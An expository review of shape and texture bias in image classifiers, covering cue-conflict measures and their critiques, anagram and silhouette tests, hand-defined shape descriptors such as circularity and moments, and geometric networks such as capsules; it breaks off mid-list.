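Shape bias is the number of answers that follow the shape divided by the number that follow either the shape or the texture. Answers that match neither are excluded. Suppose a network classifies 300 cue-conflict images, and 60 answers follow the shape, 180 follow the texture and 60 match neither. Its shape bias is 60/240, or 25%, but its shape accuracy is 60/300, or 20%. Now suppose a change in training makes the network worse at textures, so that 60 answers still follow the shape, but 60 follow the texture and 180 match neither. Its shape bias doubles to 50%, although it recognises no more shapes than before.

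*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one whose features were learned by predicting whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Shape bias was 21.9% for the ordinary network and 32.3% for the rotation-trained one. Shape accuracy was almost the same (13.5% and 14.2%), but texture accuracy was 48.2% for the ordinary network and only 29.8% for the rotation-trained one, so nearly all of the difference in shape bias came from lower texture accuracy.

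*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) uses the same formula for the score but normally reports the median over categories, so its figures are not directly comparable with a score that pools all the images.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that ImageNet does not require a network to learn much about shape, because local patterns are enough to tell most of its classes apart. To test this, they built Stylized-ImageNet by repainting ImageNet's images in styles from a collection of 79,434 paintings. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test images, so that a network could not score well just by learning the quirks of one method.

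Training a ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet instead of ImageNet raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also transferred better to the dataset it wasn't trained on. It had the right label among its top five for 79.0% of stylised pictures and 82.6% of ordinary ones, which it had never seen. The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet managed 92.9% on ordinary pictures but only 16.4% on stylised ones. Counting only the top label, the network trained on stylised pictures was less accurate on ImageNet, with 60.2% against 76.1%. Training on both datasets and then again on ImageNet alone brought that accuracy to 76.7%.

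So the same architecture can follow either shape or texture. Hermann and colleagues confirmed this with images of a large letter made of many small copies of a different letter. The large letter is the shape and the small ones are the texture, and neither is harder to learn in principle. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

They then looked for the parts of ordinary training that favour texture. One is random cropping, a standard way to add variety to a dataset, in which the network trains on a random window that can be as small as 8% of the picture. Such a window often cuts off an animal's outline but rarely removes its fur. Training on the centre of the picture instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

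Changing the appearance of the training pictures had a larger effect. With distorted colours, blur, noise, larger crops and longer training, shape bias rose to 62.2%. The network did get better at recognising shape, as its shape accuracy rose from 11.7% to 38.3%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped to 71.1%. Replacing every convolution with a local form of attention made little difference to shape bias (20.2%, against 23.2% for a matched convolutional network).

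Language guidance during training may also make networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that networks trained with it shift markedly towards shape on a small cue-conflict set.

### Shape information that the label does not use

A network that classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" may still hold information about the cat's shape. To check, Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and trained two linear classifiers on the activations of a late layer, one to identify the shape in such cue-conflict images and the other to identify the texture. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

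The linear classifiers recovered shape more accurately than texture from AlexNet's convolutional layers (77.9% against 65.6%), but less accurately from the last block of ResNet-50 (66.2% against 80.9%). ResNet-50's own classifications matched the shape in only 16.3% of images. Shape became harder to recover in layers closer to the output, so the final layers seem to discard some shape information.

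A researcher trying to explain a classifier may find features inside the network that people can understand, such as an outline or an ear, but the network's label may not depend on them. The linear classifiers were trained separately to pick out shape, and the network's output layer may weight the same activations quite differently.

### Problems with the test images

Much of the recent dispute is about the cue-conflict images. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) makes three objections to the experiment. Style transfer copies colours and bits of contour as well as texture. It also covers both the background and the object, so the texture cue fills far more of the picture than the shape cue. And the participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

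The objection about the background has direct support. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture outside the object masked out. Accuracy-corrected shape-bias scores rose substantially across the networks. For ordinary networks, masking raised scores about as much as training on stylised pictures did, without any change to the networks. A blank background also makes the outline easier to find, so some of the gain may reflect better recognition of shape. Either way, the score depends heavily on how much texture surrounds the object.

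In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people can't agree on what the texture is, a network's failure to name it is hard to interpret.

They also object to restricting the answers to a few preselected classes. If a network's top three predictions are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and "rabbit" is not on the list, the test records "cat". Averaged over the convolutional networks they tested, the restricted answers matched the shape in 20% of images and the texture in 30%. With all classes allowed, the figures were 4% and 21%, and about three quarters of the answers matched neither. Calculated from these averages, the shape bias is about 40% with the restriction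 and 16% without it.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, half of them classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks, and half by texture, such as strawberries. Instead of a ratio of correct answers, it starts from a separate sensitivity for each cue:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the position of the right label in the network's full ranking for image $i$. A right label in first place counts 1, in second place 0.5, and in hundredth place 0.01. It matters to keep the two sensitivities separate because a ratio would be the same for a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy as for one with 80% and 20%.

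On REFINED-BIAS, texture accounts for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, so the network is about equally sensitive to both. On the cue-conflict images, its texture preference was 0.77. The two tests measure different things. REFINED-BIAS presents each cue in a pure form to measure how well a network recognises it, while the cue-conflict images measure which cue the network follows when the two disagree. Kim and colleagues also chose classes for which both cues would be easy to recognise, and a different selection could change the result.

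Despite these objections, people and standard networks are unlikely to behave alike on cue-conflict images. The gap between people and ResNet-50 is 74 percentage points, and icons and backgrounds are unlikely to explain all of it. But the objections do weaken the case for reading "22%" as a measure of how much a network relies on shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

A network might follow texture in a conflict only because the texture is more conspicuous there. To find out what networks need, Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so as to weaken one cue and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories and four alterations:

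- cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, to break up global shape
- doing the same with a 6 × 6 grid, to break up local shape, meaning the contours of individual parts
- smoothing surfaces with a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but largely spares strong edges, to weaken texture
- converting the picture to greyscale, to remove colour

Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names or answering "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a family of models trained to match pictures with captions.

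| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture but only 28% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They also conclude that better training reduces the reliance on local shape.

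The conclusion depends on comparing a shuffle with a filter, which may not be equally severe. By the researchers' own measure, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape, so a network that relied equally on both cues would probably lose more accuracy from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet. With the milder 3 × 3 shuffle, the basic ResNet-50 instead loses slightly more accuracy from the filter.

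Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe every picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements that involve no neural network. From the unaltered pictures, they compute how far apart the categories lie compared with the spread inside each category, and call this ratio J. They then alter the pictures and compute J again with the same measurements. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is the share of J that the alteration destroys:

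$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If J falls from 4 to 3, for instance, the SDI is 0.25. A texture alteration and a shape alteration with the same SDI do similar damage to the differences between categories, so one can compare their effects on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture and smooth warping to weaken shape. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks they tested, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

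The calibration alone probably didn't reverse the result, because Jiang and colleagues also changed the alterations. In their preliminary test, which used one fixed setting for each alteration and didn't match the SDI, blur already reduced accuracy more than warping did for four of the five networks. ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also removes texture less selectively than the bilateral filter, because it softens contours too. In their checks, one of the two shape measures fell to 0.57 of its original value under blur. Running the original filter and shuffle at matched SDI values would help separate the effect of the calibration from that of the new alterations.

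Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to these alterations, networks and pictures, and to the hand-designed measurements behind the SDI. They also point out that their result and the cue-conflict result concern different things. A network could follow texture whenever it conflicts with shape and still lose most of its accuracy without shape, or the reverse.

The answer also depends on the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical datasets and five sets of aerial and satellite images. Smoothing away texture substantially hurt performance on all the aerial and satellite sets, where classes such as fields and residential areas look like patterns from above. Removing colour caused a large drop on all the medical sets except a set of chest X-rays, which have no colour. A designer who wants to add shape to a medical classifier can't assume that results from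 everyday photographs carry over.

### The whole arrangement of parts

When Burgert and colleagues cut pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy. A tile that large can contain a cat's whole head, which is enough to identify the cat. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore reveals little about whether a person or a network can use the overall arrangement, because neither needs it to recognize the object.

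Doshi and colleagues made visual anagrams, which are pairs of images that differ only in how the same 16 square tiles are arranged. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. An image generator produces both images at once. At each step, it computes one change that would make the current picture look more like a wolf and another that would make the rearranged picture look more like an elephant, then applies both to the shared tiles. Because the tiles are identical, a network that only collected local evidence would have no basis for classifying the two images differently.

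The dataset has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly, so random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network can't raise this score by getting worse at recognizing texture, though it can raise its shape bias that way.

ResNet-50 scored 16.7% (12 of 72 pairs). A vision transformer trained on labels scored 23.6%, while one of similar size trained on pictures with text (SigLIP) scored 77.8%, although the two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). The best models came close to human performance. BagNets, which can only combine evidence from small patches, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the seams between tiles aren't enough to find the answer.

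Training on stylised pictures raised shape bias a lot but had little or no effect on this score. This fits the suspicion that such training may teach a network to ignore texture, or to use local contours, without teaching it how the parts fit together. Across all 86 networks, however, shape bias and this score were moderately correlated (0.64).

Doshi and colleagues also examined how the better models do this. In DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1%, they restricted self-attention so that each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away. In the middle layers, this sharply lowered the score. Blocking only the nearby patches hardly changed it. The model evidently combines information from distant parts of the picture, mostly in its middle layers. Restricting attention to nearby patches had a smaller effect on the low-scoring transformer.

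These results show that a network can use the whole arrangement when no other cue will help, but not that DINOv2 does so when it labels an ordinary photograph of a wolf, where the fur and the face would be enough. The anagrams also cover only nine kinds of animal, and all are paintings with plain dark textures made by one image generator.

### Vision-language models

Many people now classify pictures with vision-language models, which feed the output of an image network into a language model and answer in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) asked such models to pick one of the 16 categories for each cue-conflict image. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50 but below people. Much of this bias seems to come from the image network, since a CLIP model that many of them build on scores about 60%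 by itself.

The wording of the prompt also affects shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues varied one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt. This had little effect on how often the model named one of the two cues, so both cues must have been available to the language model. It makes little sense to report a single shape bias for such a system without giving the prompt.

These were models from 2023 and 2024, and later tests disagree. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) concludes that vision-language models, unlike people, rely on texture more than shape. Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026), in *BareBones*, removed texture altogether. They showed 26 models full-colour pictures and then only the white silhouettes of the same objects on black. Their hardest set consists of 1,160 Pokémon, the cartoon creatures from the game series. These are some of the results:

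| Model | Full colour | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

Baranwal and colleagues describe a consistent collapse without texture, but the size of the drop varies widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no drop, though it recognised few of the creatures to begin with. The average for 16 open models fell from 41.4% to 6.2% on a set of ImageNet objects, but only from 47.5% to 46.5% on a set of thin objects.

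Silhouettes remove colour, background and every contour inside the outline as well as texture, so the drop can't be attributed to the loss of texture alone. Inner contours, such as those of an eye or a folded wing, are part of an object's shape too. Baranwal and colleagues also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels, and they acknowledge that low resolution may explain some of the errors.

*ChromouVQA* (2025) found almost the opposite pattern with different pictures. The models it tested did well on clean silhouettes but poorly when similar shapes were hidden in a field of coloured dots, where people could still make them out. In that test, the models could recognise an outline but had trouble separating it from the pattern around it. Cue-conflict images with texture across the whole background also require this separation.

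## What can be read from a classifier that uses hand-defined shape measurements?

A classifier that measures shape directly must first separate the object from its surroundings. The remaining steps can be simple enough to check with a calculator. The program traces the object's outline, computes a few numbers from it and applies a rule such as "round if the circularity is above 0.7". A reader can see why the program called an object round from its circularity and the rule, without a heat map. Whether that reason means what it appears to mean depends on the outline and on how the program computes the numbers.

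### From picture to measurement

*The Morpho-Kinetic Landscape of Macrophage Modes During Wound Healing in Zebrafish* (2025), a study of immune cells in microscope videos, uses a typical version of the procedure:

1. Apply a brightness threshold, so that bright pixels count as cell and dark ones as background.
2. Starting from a point inside the cell, collect all the cell pixels connected to it. They form a mask, a picture that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
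3. Trace the edge with marching squares, an algorithm that examines each block of four neighbouring pixels and draws a short line where the edge crosses it.
4. Add up the distances between consecutive points of the outline to get the perimeter P, and compute the enclosed area A from their coordinates:

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\Big|\sum_i (x_i\, y_{i+1} - x_{i+1}\, y_i)\Big|$$

Area and perimeter both grow when the camera moves closer. Circularity combines them into a number that doesn't:

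$$C = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

A circle has the shortest perimeter for its area and scores 1. A square scores π/4, or 0.785. A 1-by-4 rectangle has area 4 and perimeter 10, so it scores 0.503. Under the 0.7 rule, the circle and the square count as round, but the rectangle doesn't. A reader who thinks the square shouldn't count as round can see that raising the threshold to 0.9 would exclude it.

### A circle that scores below a square

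These values are for ideal shapes. On a pixel grid, perimeter is harder to measure than area. *Probing the Morphology of Polarized Emission Induced by Fluctuation Dynamo* (2024), an astrophysics paper, found that counting cells gives a good area at high resolution, while the perimeter is sensitive to how the program draws the contour. *On the reliability of the fractal dimension measure of solar magnetic features* compares three definitions of perimeter. A single pixel has a perimeter of 4 when its outer sides are added up, but 1 when edge pixels are counted. The first definition gives a circularity of 0.785 and the second gives 12.6, although the maximum should be 1.

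Suppose a program measures perimeter along the pixel edges. On a circle of radius 10, the path from the top to the rightmost point goes 10 across and 10 down. The four quarters add up to 80, although the true perimeter is 62.8. Finer pixels don't reduce the error, because the smaller steps still add up to the same total.

| Shape | True perimeter | Circularity | Perimeter along pixel edges | Circularity |
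|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, radius 10 | 62.8 | 1.00 | 80 | 0.62 |
| Upright square, side 20 | 80 | 0.785 | 80 | 0.785 |
| Same square, turned by 45° | 80 | 0.785 | 113 | 0.39 |
| Upright 10-by-40 rectangle | 100 | 0.503 | 100 | 0.503 |

The rule now rejects the circle and accepts the upright square. No threshold can do the reverse, because the square scores higher. Rotating the square also changes whether the rule accepts it. This is an old problem. *Multi-Objective Software Suite of Two-Dimensional Shape Descriptors for Object-Based Image Analysis* (2017) credits Rosenfeld with the observation that squares or octagons can score above digitised circles, and that software's "roundness" measure gives a square the maximum score of 1.

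Marching squares is much more accurate because it cuts the corners of the staircase. On a mask of the same circle, it gives a perimeter of about 66 and a circularity of about 0.90, so a perfect circle might still fail the stricter threshold of 0.9.

The rule is still fully readable, and "circularity was 0.62, below 0.7" is a faithful explanation of what the program did. But the number no longer measures circularity accurately, so a reader who concludes from it that the object wasn't round would be misled. The error is easy to catch by measuring a drawn circle, because its correct circularity is known, whereas a channel in a neural network has no known correct value to check against.

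### Moments and Fourier descriptors

Moments, the position-weighted sums of brightness, avoid the perimeter altogether. On a mask, $m_{00}$ is the area, and the centre of the bright area, $(\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, is the object's centroid. Measuring positions from the centroid makes the moments independent of where the object is, and dividing by a power of the area makes them independent of its size:

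$$\mu_{pq} = \sum_x \sum_y (x-\bar{x})^p (y-\bar{y})^q\, I(x,y), \qquad \eta_{pq} = \frac{\mu_{pq}}{\mu_{00}^{\,1+(p+q)/2}}$$

In 1962 Ming-Kuei Hu published seven combinations of these numbers that also stay the same when the object turns. The first two are

$$\phi_1 = \eta_{20} + \eta_{02}, \qquad \phi_2 = (\eta_{20} - \eta_{02})^2 + 4\eta_{11}^2$$

The first of Hu's seven moment invariants measures how far the object spreads out from its centre, and the second measures how elongated it is. A square has the values 0.167 and 0, and a 1-by-4 rectangle has 0.354 and 0.098. The other five involve third-order moments and are hard to describe in everyday words, so a feature isn't necessarily easy to interpret just because a person wrote its formula.

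*The Cellular Potts Model on Disordered Lattices* (2024), a study of simulated cells on a grid, bases "circularity" on moments because perimeter is hard to define there. One such measure is $1/(2\pi\phi_1)$, which gives 1 for a circle, 0.955 for a square and 0.449 for the rectangle. A square's circularity could be 0.785 using perimeter or 0.955 using moments. A ragged edge adds a lot of perimeter but little area, so it barely changes the moment version, which can be good or bad depending on the task.

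Moments computed from a mask describe only shape, but those computed from an ordinary photograph also reflect shading and surface pattern, which affect the brightness values.

Fourier descriptors use only the outline. Take n points along it, write each as a complex number $z_j = x_j + i y_j$, and compute

$$Z_k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} z_j\, e^{-2\pi i jk/n}$$

$Z_0$ is the centre of the points, $Z_1$ describes a circle, and the other terms stretch that circle and add finer and finer bumps. Moving the object changes only $Z_0$. Enlarging it multiplies the other terms by the same factor, and turning it or starting at a different point changes only their phases. None of these changes affects the ratios $|Z_k|/|Z_1|$. For an ellipse with half-axes a and b, sampled at equal steps of its angle parameter, the only ratio that isn't zero is $|Z_{-1}|/|Z_1| = (a-b)/(a+b)$, which is 0.6 for half-axes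 of 4 and 1. Like φ₂, this ratio has a plain meaning, which is elongation. The ratio for k = 13 is harder to picture, and since the ratios leave out the phases, they don't show where on the outline its bumps are.

### When the explanation is the calculation

The best argument for these classifiers is that the explanation is the computation itself. If an object has an area of 300 and a perimeter of 80, its circularity is 0.589 and the program classifies it as "not round". With the same area, a perimeter below about 73.4 would change the answer. A person with the rule can predict the output for any measured object and how a change in the measurements would alter it.

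This holds only from the mask onwards. For example, if a circle with dark and light stripes sits on a light background, a threshold that keeps dark pixels will keep only the dark stripes. The program then measures several thin bars and correctly reports that none of them is round. The rule uses only shape, but the surface pattern determined the result. A reader would not suspect this from the rule alone, so the explanation should include the mask, where the problem is easy to see.

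The rule also becomes harder to follow with more measurements. A weighted sum of circularity, seven Hu invariants and 20 Fourier ratios has 28 weights. The weight on circularity gives the effect of changing circularity alone, but almost any change to an outline that alters its circularity also alters the other measurements. A person can still inspect each step, but can no longer work out in their head what would change the answer.

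### Comparing thousands of outlines

A shape can have low circularity because it is elongated or because its edge is ragged. A smooth ellipse four times as long as it is wide scores about 0.54, and a disc whose ragged edge makes its perimeter 40% longer scores 0.51. *Explainable Binary Classification of Separable Shape Ensembles* (Grey, Glaws and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that distinguishes the two. It uses microscope images of ice and steel in which software has already traced the boundaries of thousands of small crystals, called grains. The "binary classification" tests whether the grains in two images differ in shape, and if so how, rather than labelling a single image.

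They place 500 points along each outline and store the centred coordinates in a table X with 500 rows and two columns. They then factor it:

$$X = \tilde{X} P$$

P is a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix whose three independent numbers describe the grain's size and how it is stretched. Grey and colleagues call this scale. $\tilde{X}$ contains the "undulation", the part of the shape that no stretching can produce. A circle and an ellipse have the same undulation and differ only in scale. Grey and colleagues point out that area, perimeter and curvature all differ between the two, so someone using those measurements could detect a difference without learning that it is pure stretching.

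They summarise undulation in 150 coordinates, keep the three for scale, and compare the two images on each group separately with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(u,u')] + E[k(v,v')] - 2\,E[k(u,v)]$$

Here u and u′ are grains from one image, v and v′ are grains from the other, and k is large for similar grains. If both images come from the same distribution, grains are as similar across images as within them, and the result is zero apart from sampling noise. The two tests together give one of four verdicts, and Grey and colleagues show an example of each:

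| Images compared | Outlines | Undulation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of one ice sample | 933 | No difference found | No difference found |
| Two ice samples | 2,566 | No difference found | Different |
| The two parts again, one of them smoothed | 933 | Different | No difference found |
| Two steel images, one probably out of focus | 5,605 | Different | Different |

The pair with smoothing is the most informative because it uses the same division of the same ice sample as the first pair. Smoothing was the only change, and it altered only the result for undulation. This is good evidence that the undulation coordinates respond to undulation, even when the difference is barely visible.

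It also shows how a correct explanation can mislead. The ice was the same, and a setting in the image software produced the difference. A materials scientist suspected that the microscope's focus caused the difference in the steel pair. A reader who took "the undulation differs" as a fact about the material would have been wrong about the ice and probably about the steel. Grey and colleagues acknowledge that everything depends on "a reliable and robust segmentation".

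Four chosen pairs can't show how often the method reports a false difference or misses a real one. The explanation is readable because it reduces 153 coordinates to two verdicts, but it doesn't identify which bumps or corners differ. Grey and colleagues list more detailed explanations as future work.

### Outline and colour in one model

*A Functional Data Framework For Analyzing Shapes and Textures in Images* (Moindjié, 2026) labels single images using both the outline and the surface. Older statistical methods for shape relied on landmarks, matching points such as the tip of a leaf that a person marks on every image. Moindjié calls marking them highly subjective and time-consuming, and replaces them with a continuous curve. Otsu's method picks a brightness threshold automatically, marching squares traces the outline, and 30 smooth waves approximate it. The program then aligns every outline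 with the average one. This removes the need for annotation but loses some meaning, because a point is identified only by how far around the curve it lies, rather than as a recognizable part such as the tip.

To compare surfaces, Moindjié maps the inside of every object onto the same disc. A point halfway from the object's centre to its edge goes halfway from the disc's centre to its edge. This works only if a straight line from the object's centre to any other point in it stays inside the object, which is true of a bottle but not of a horseshoe. Moindjié calls the result texture, although it includes plain colour as well as surface pattern.

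The decision is a linear score:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \langle \beta_T, T \rangle + \langle \beta_C, C \rangle$$

T is the surface, C is the aligned outline, and each angle bracket multiplies two functions point by point and adds up the products. The outline and the surface contribute separately to the score, so a reader could see how much each one added for every image. A reader could also draw $\beta_C$ along the average outline to see where a bulge raises the score.

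The test used 2,148 photographs of pistachios, 1,232 Kirmizi and 916 Siirt, with the background already removed. Moindjié rotated and shrank them at random. The model reached accuracies of 0.77 and 0.76 with two ways of fitting the weights, while linear models that used the whole image as a surface reached 0.63 and 0.57. Always answering "Kirmizi" would also have given 0.57. The comparison models used the rotated and shrunken images without aligning them, so the gain may come from the alignment rather than from describing shape explicitly.

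It's also unclear whether shape contributed much, because Siirt pistachios are lighter in colour on average and Moindjié didn't test a model with only the outline or only the surface. Nor does the paper show the fitted weights, which would have revealed how much each contributed to the model's predictions. So the framework makes a faithful explanation easy to produce, but the study doesn't produce one. It also doesn't compare the model with a convolutional network, so we don't know how much accuracy is lost in exchange for this transparency.

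### Where outlines are clean enough

Pistachios on an empty background are close to the ideal case for shape measurements because each image contains one object that is uncovered and stands out clearly. Some medical images come close too, once someone has segmented them. *A geometry-first tutorial for time-resolved morphological analysis with PyPETANA* (2026) measures the area and perimeter of tumour nodules from their masks. A compact nodule has a perimeter close to that of a circle with the same area. For an invasive nodule with an irregular front, a ratio based on the two measurements was about 1.73 to 1.82, well above the compact nodule's value. The ratio reflects the ragged edge, which is what a doctor wants to know about, so it can also serve as the reason for a classification. But the benchmark only illustrates the difference on a few example images and doesn't test a diagnosis.

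Photographs of animals are much harder. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Shape Recognition by Learning Deep Shape-aware Features*, compared Hu's invariants and Fourier descriptors with neural networks on five sets of shapes. The program saw one or five labelled examples from each of five classes and had to classify new shapes, so guessing gives 20%. These are the results with five examples:

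| Shapes | Hu's invariants | Fourier descriptors | Shi and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple geometric shapes | 87.5% | 65.6% | 92.6% |
| Leaves | 64.4% | 55.0% | 93.8% |
| Machine parts | 50.2% | 62.5% | 97.8% |
| Objects from Caltech 101 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 89.1% |
| Animals | 22.7% | 23.8% | 54.5% |

On the simple shapes, Hu's invariants beat two standard networks for learning from few examples, which reached 80.8% and 83.2%. They were barely better than guessing on the animals. This kind of weakness led Singh and colleagues to learn their moments instead of defining them by hand.

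The descriptors are only partly responsible for the low accuracy. An animal's silhouette changes with its pose and the camera angle, and even the best network misclassified almost half of the animals. The silhouettes may also contain errors, because Shi and colleagues used a neural network to cut the animals out of the photographs. If such a network cuts off a tail, the measurements describe an animal without one. Even a rule that uses three readable measurements then depends on millions of weights that people can't interpret. The test also allowed very few examples, and a classifier with thousands of silhouettes per class might be more accurate with the same measurements.

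Hand-defined measurements suit tasks in which the camera angle is fixed, the whole outline is visible and the classes differ in outline. Images of cells, grains, seeds and machine parts often meet these conditions. The measurements are harder to use on a photograph of a cat on a sofa, where most of the difficulty is in finding the cat's outline.

### A formula for the outline is not a reason

A more precise description of shape doesn't make a decision easier to understand. *Neuro-Symbolic Geometric Abstraction (NeuSOGA)* (Li, Hong et al., 2026) turns an object's outline into an explicit formula. The system finds the points deep inside the object and passes them as prompts to Segment Anything, a large neural network that cuts out objects. It then smooths the resulting outline and reduces it to a polygon with relatively few corners. From the polygon it builds a function F(x, y) that is zero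 exactly on a smooth version of the outline. Anyone can inspect the formula, and moving a corner changes the shape in a predictable way.

Li and colleagues claim "intrinsic explainability" for their system and describe the whole process as fully interpretable, although it uses Segment Anything, an opaque network. They judged the results on four qualitative criteria, including whether the main structures stay recognisable and how compact the description is. The system doesn't assign classes, so there was no decision to explain. They also acknowledge that it doesn't yet reason about the formulas, for example by discovering symmetries or repeated parts.

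Suppose someone added a classifier. The polygon for an airplane has between 97 and 132 corners, depending on the view, so the classifier would receive roughly 200 to 260 coordinates. Each coordinate is easy to interpret because it helps give the position of one corner. But if a neural network then mixed them through several layers and returned "airplane", a reader would know what shape the network had received, but not whether the wings, the tail or a single corner near the nose had determined the label. To find out, someone would have to move the wings and see whether the label changed, just as with a network that starts from pixels. The formula would make that experiment easier, because someone could move a wing by moving a few corners, without changing the rest of the outline.

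## Do deep networks with built-in geometry explain their decisions better?

Hand-defined shape measurements work well on clean outlines, but in an ordinary photograph a neural network usually has to find the outline first. Some researchers therefore build the geometry into the network and train it with the rest of the model. The network computes a pose, a moment or a deformation as a step toward choosing a label, and a person can extract and inspect that quantity.

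The label may not depend on the readable quantity, because these networks can usually use other features, and training rewards correct labels whichever features produce them. To judge whether it does, readers need to know where the quantity enters the calculation and whether anyone has tested how changing it affects the label.

### Capsules and their poses

In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) built a network from capsules, which are groups of units that together output a vector (a list of numbers). The vector's length represents the probability that an object or part is present. Its direction represents the pose (position, size and orientation) and other properties such as stroke thickness. Their network for handwritten digits ends in ten capsules, one per digit, each of which outputs 16 numbers. The network picks the digit whose capsule has the longest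 vector.

To find out what the 16 numbers meant, they trained a decoder, a second network that redraws the digit from its capsule's vector. They then changed one number at a time, by up to 0.25 in either direction, and looked at the redrawn digit. One number almost always controlled the digit's width. Others controlled skew, stroke thickness or a detail of a particular digit, such as the size of the loop in a 6. Some changed several properties at once.

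The experiment is good evidence that many of the numbers are legible. But it shows their effect on the decoder's drawing and not on the label, which depends only on length. If one of the numbers is $v$ and someone adds $\delta$ to it, the squared length changes by

$$2v\delta + \delta^2$$

If the number for width is 0.3 in one picture and −0.3 in another, adding 0.1 changes the digit in the same way in both, but it raises the capsule's squared length by 0.07 in the first and lowers it by 0.05 in the second. Sabour and colleagues wanted a capsule's direction to represent the digit's pose and its length to represent the digit's presence, so an ideal capsule would keep the same length in every pose. The pose would then describe how someone wrote the 5 without explaining why the network called it a 5.

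The poses of the parts could still explain the label. Each capsule predicts the output of the capsules above it and sends more of its output to those whose output matches its prediction. Ideally, this builds a hierarchy in which strokes belong to loops and loops belong to digits. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) looked for such hierarchies in 121 capsule architectures and found none. In one design with 16 capsules in most layers, a capsule in the second or third layer had fewer than two effective targets on average, so the connections hardly depended on the picture. Only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were still active after training. The capsules' lengths also changed when the researchers rotated or stretched the digit, which shouldn't happen if length represents only whether a part is present.

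### Moments with learned weights

The Deep Geometric Moments network of Singh and colleagues keeps the form of a classical moment, but it learns both the position weights, which were $x^p y^q$, and the values that they multiply. For ImageNet it works as follows:

1. The network cuts a 256 × 256 picture into patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which gives a grid of 32 × 32 cells. ResNet layers turn this grid into feature maps $f_k$, of which the smaller versions have 256, without shrinking them.
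2. A small separate network takes the coordinates (x, y) of a cell and returns one weight for each map. Singh and colleagues call these weights the coordinate bases, $g_k(x,y)$. They replace $x^p y^q$.
3. The moment of map k is the average product over the $N \times N$ cells:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{x,y} g_k(x,y)\, f_k(x,y)$$

4. From these moments, two more layers predict six numbers per map. The network uses them to rotate, stretch, slant or shift the coordinate grid, and then recomputes the bases and the moments. This is the affine adjustment.
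5. The network repeats the procedure, usually for four levels in total, and adds the products $g_k f_k$ to the features that it passes on.
6. A linear layer computes the logit of each class c from the last set of moments:

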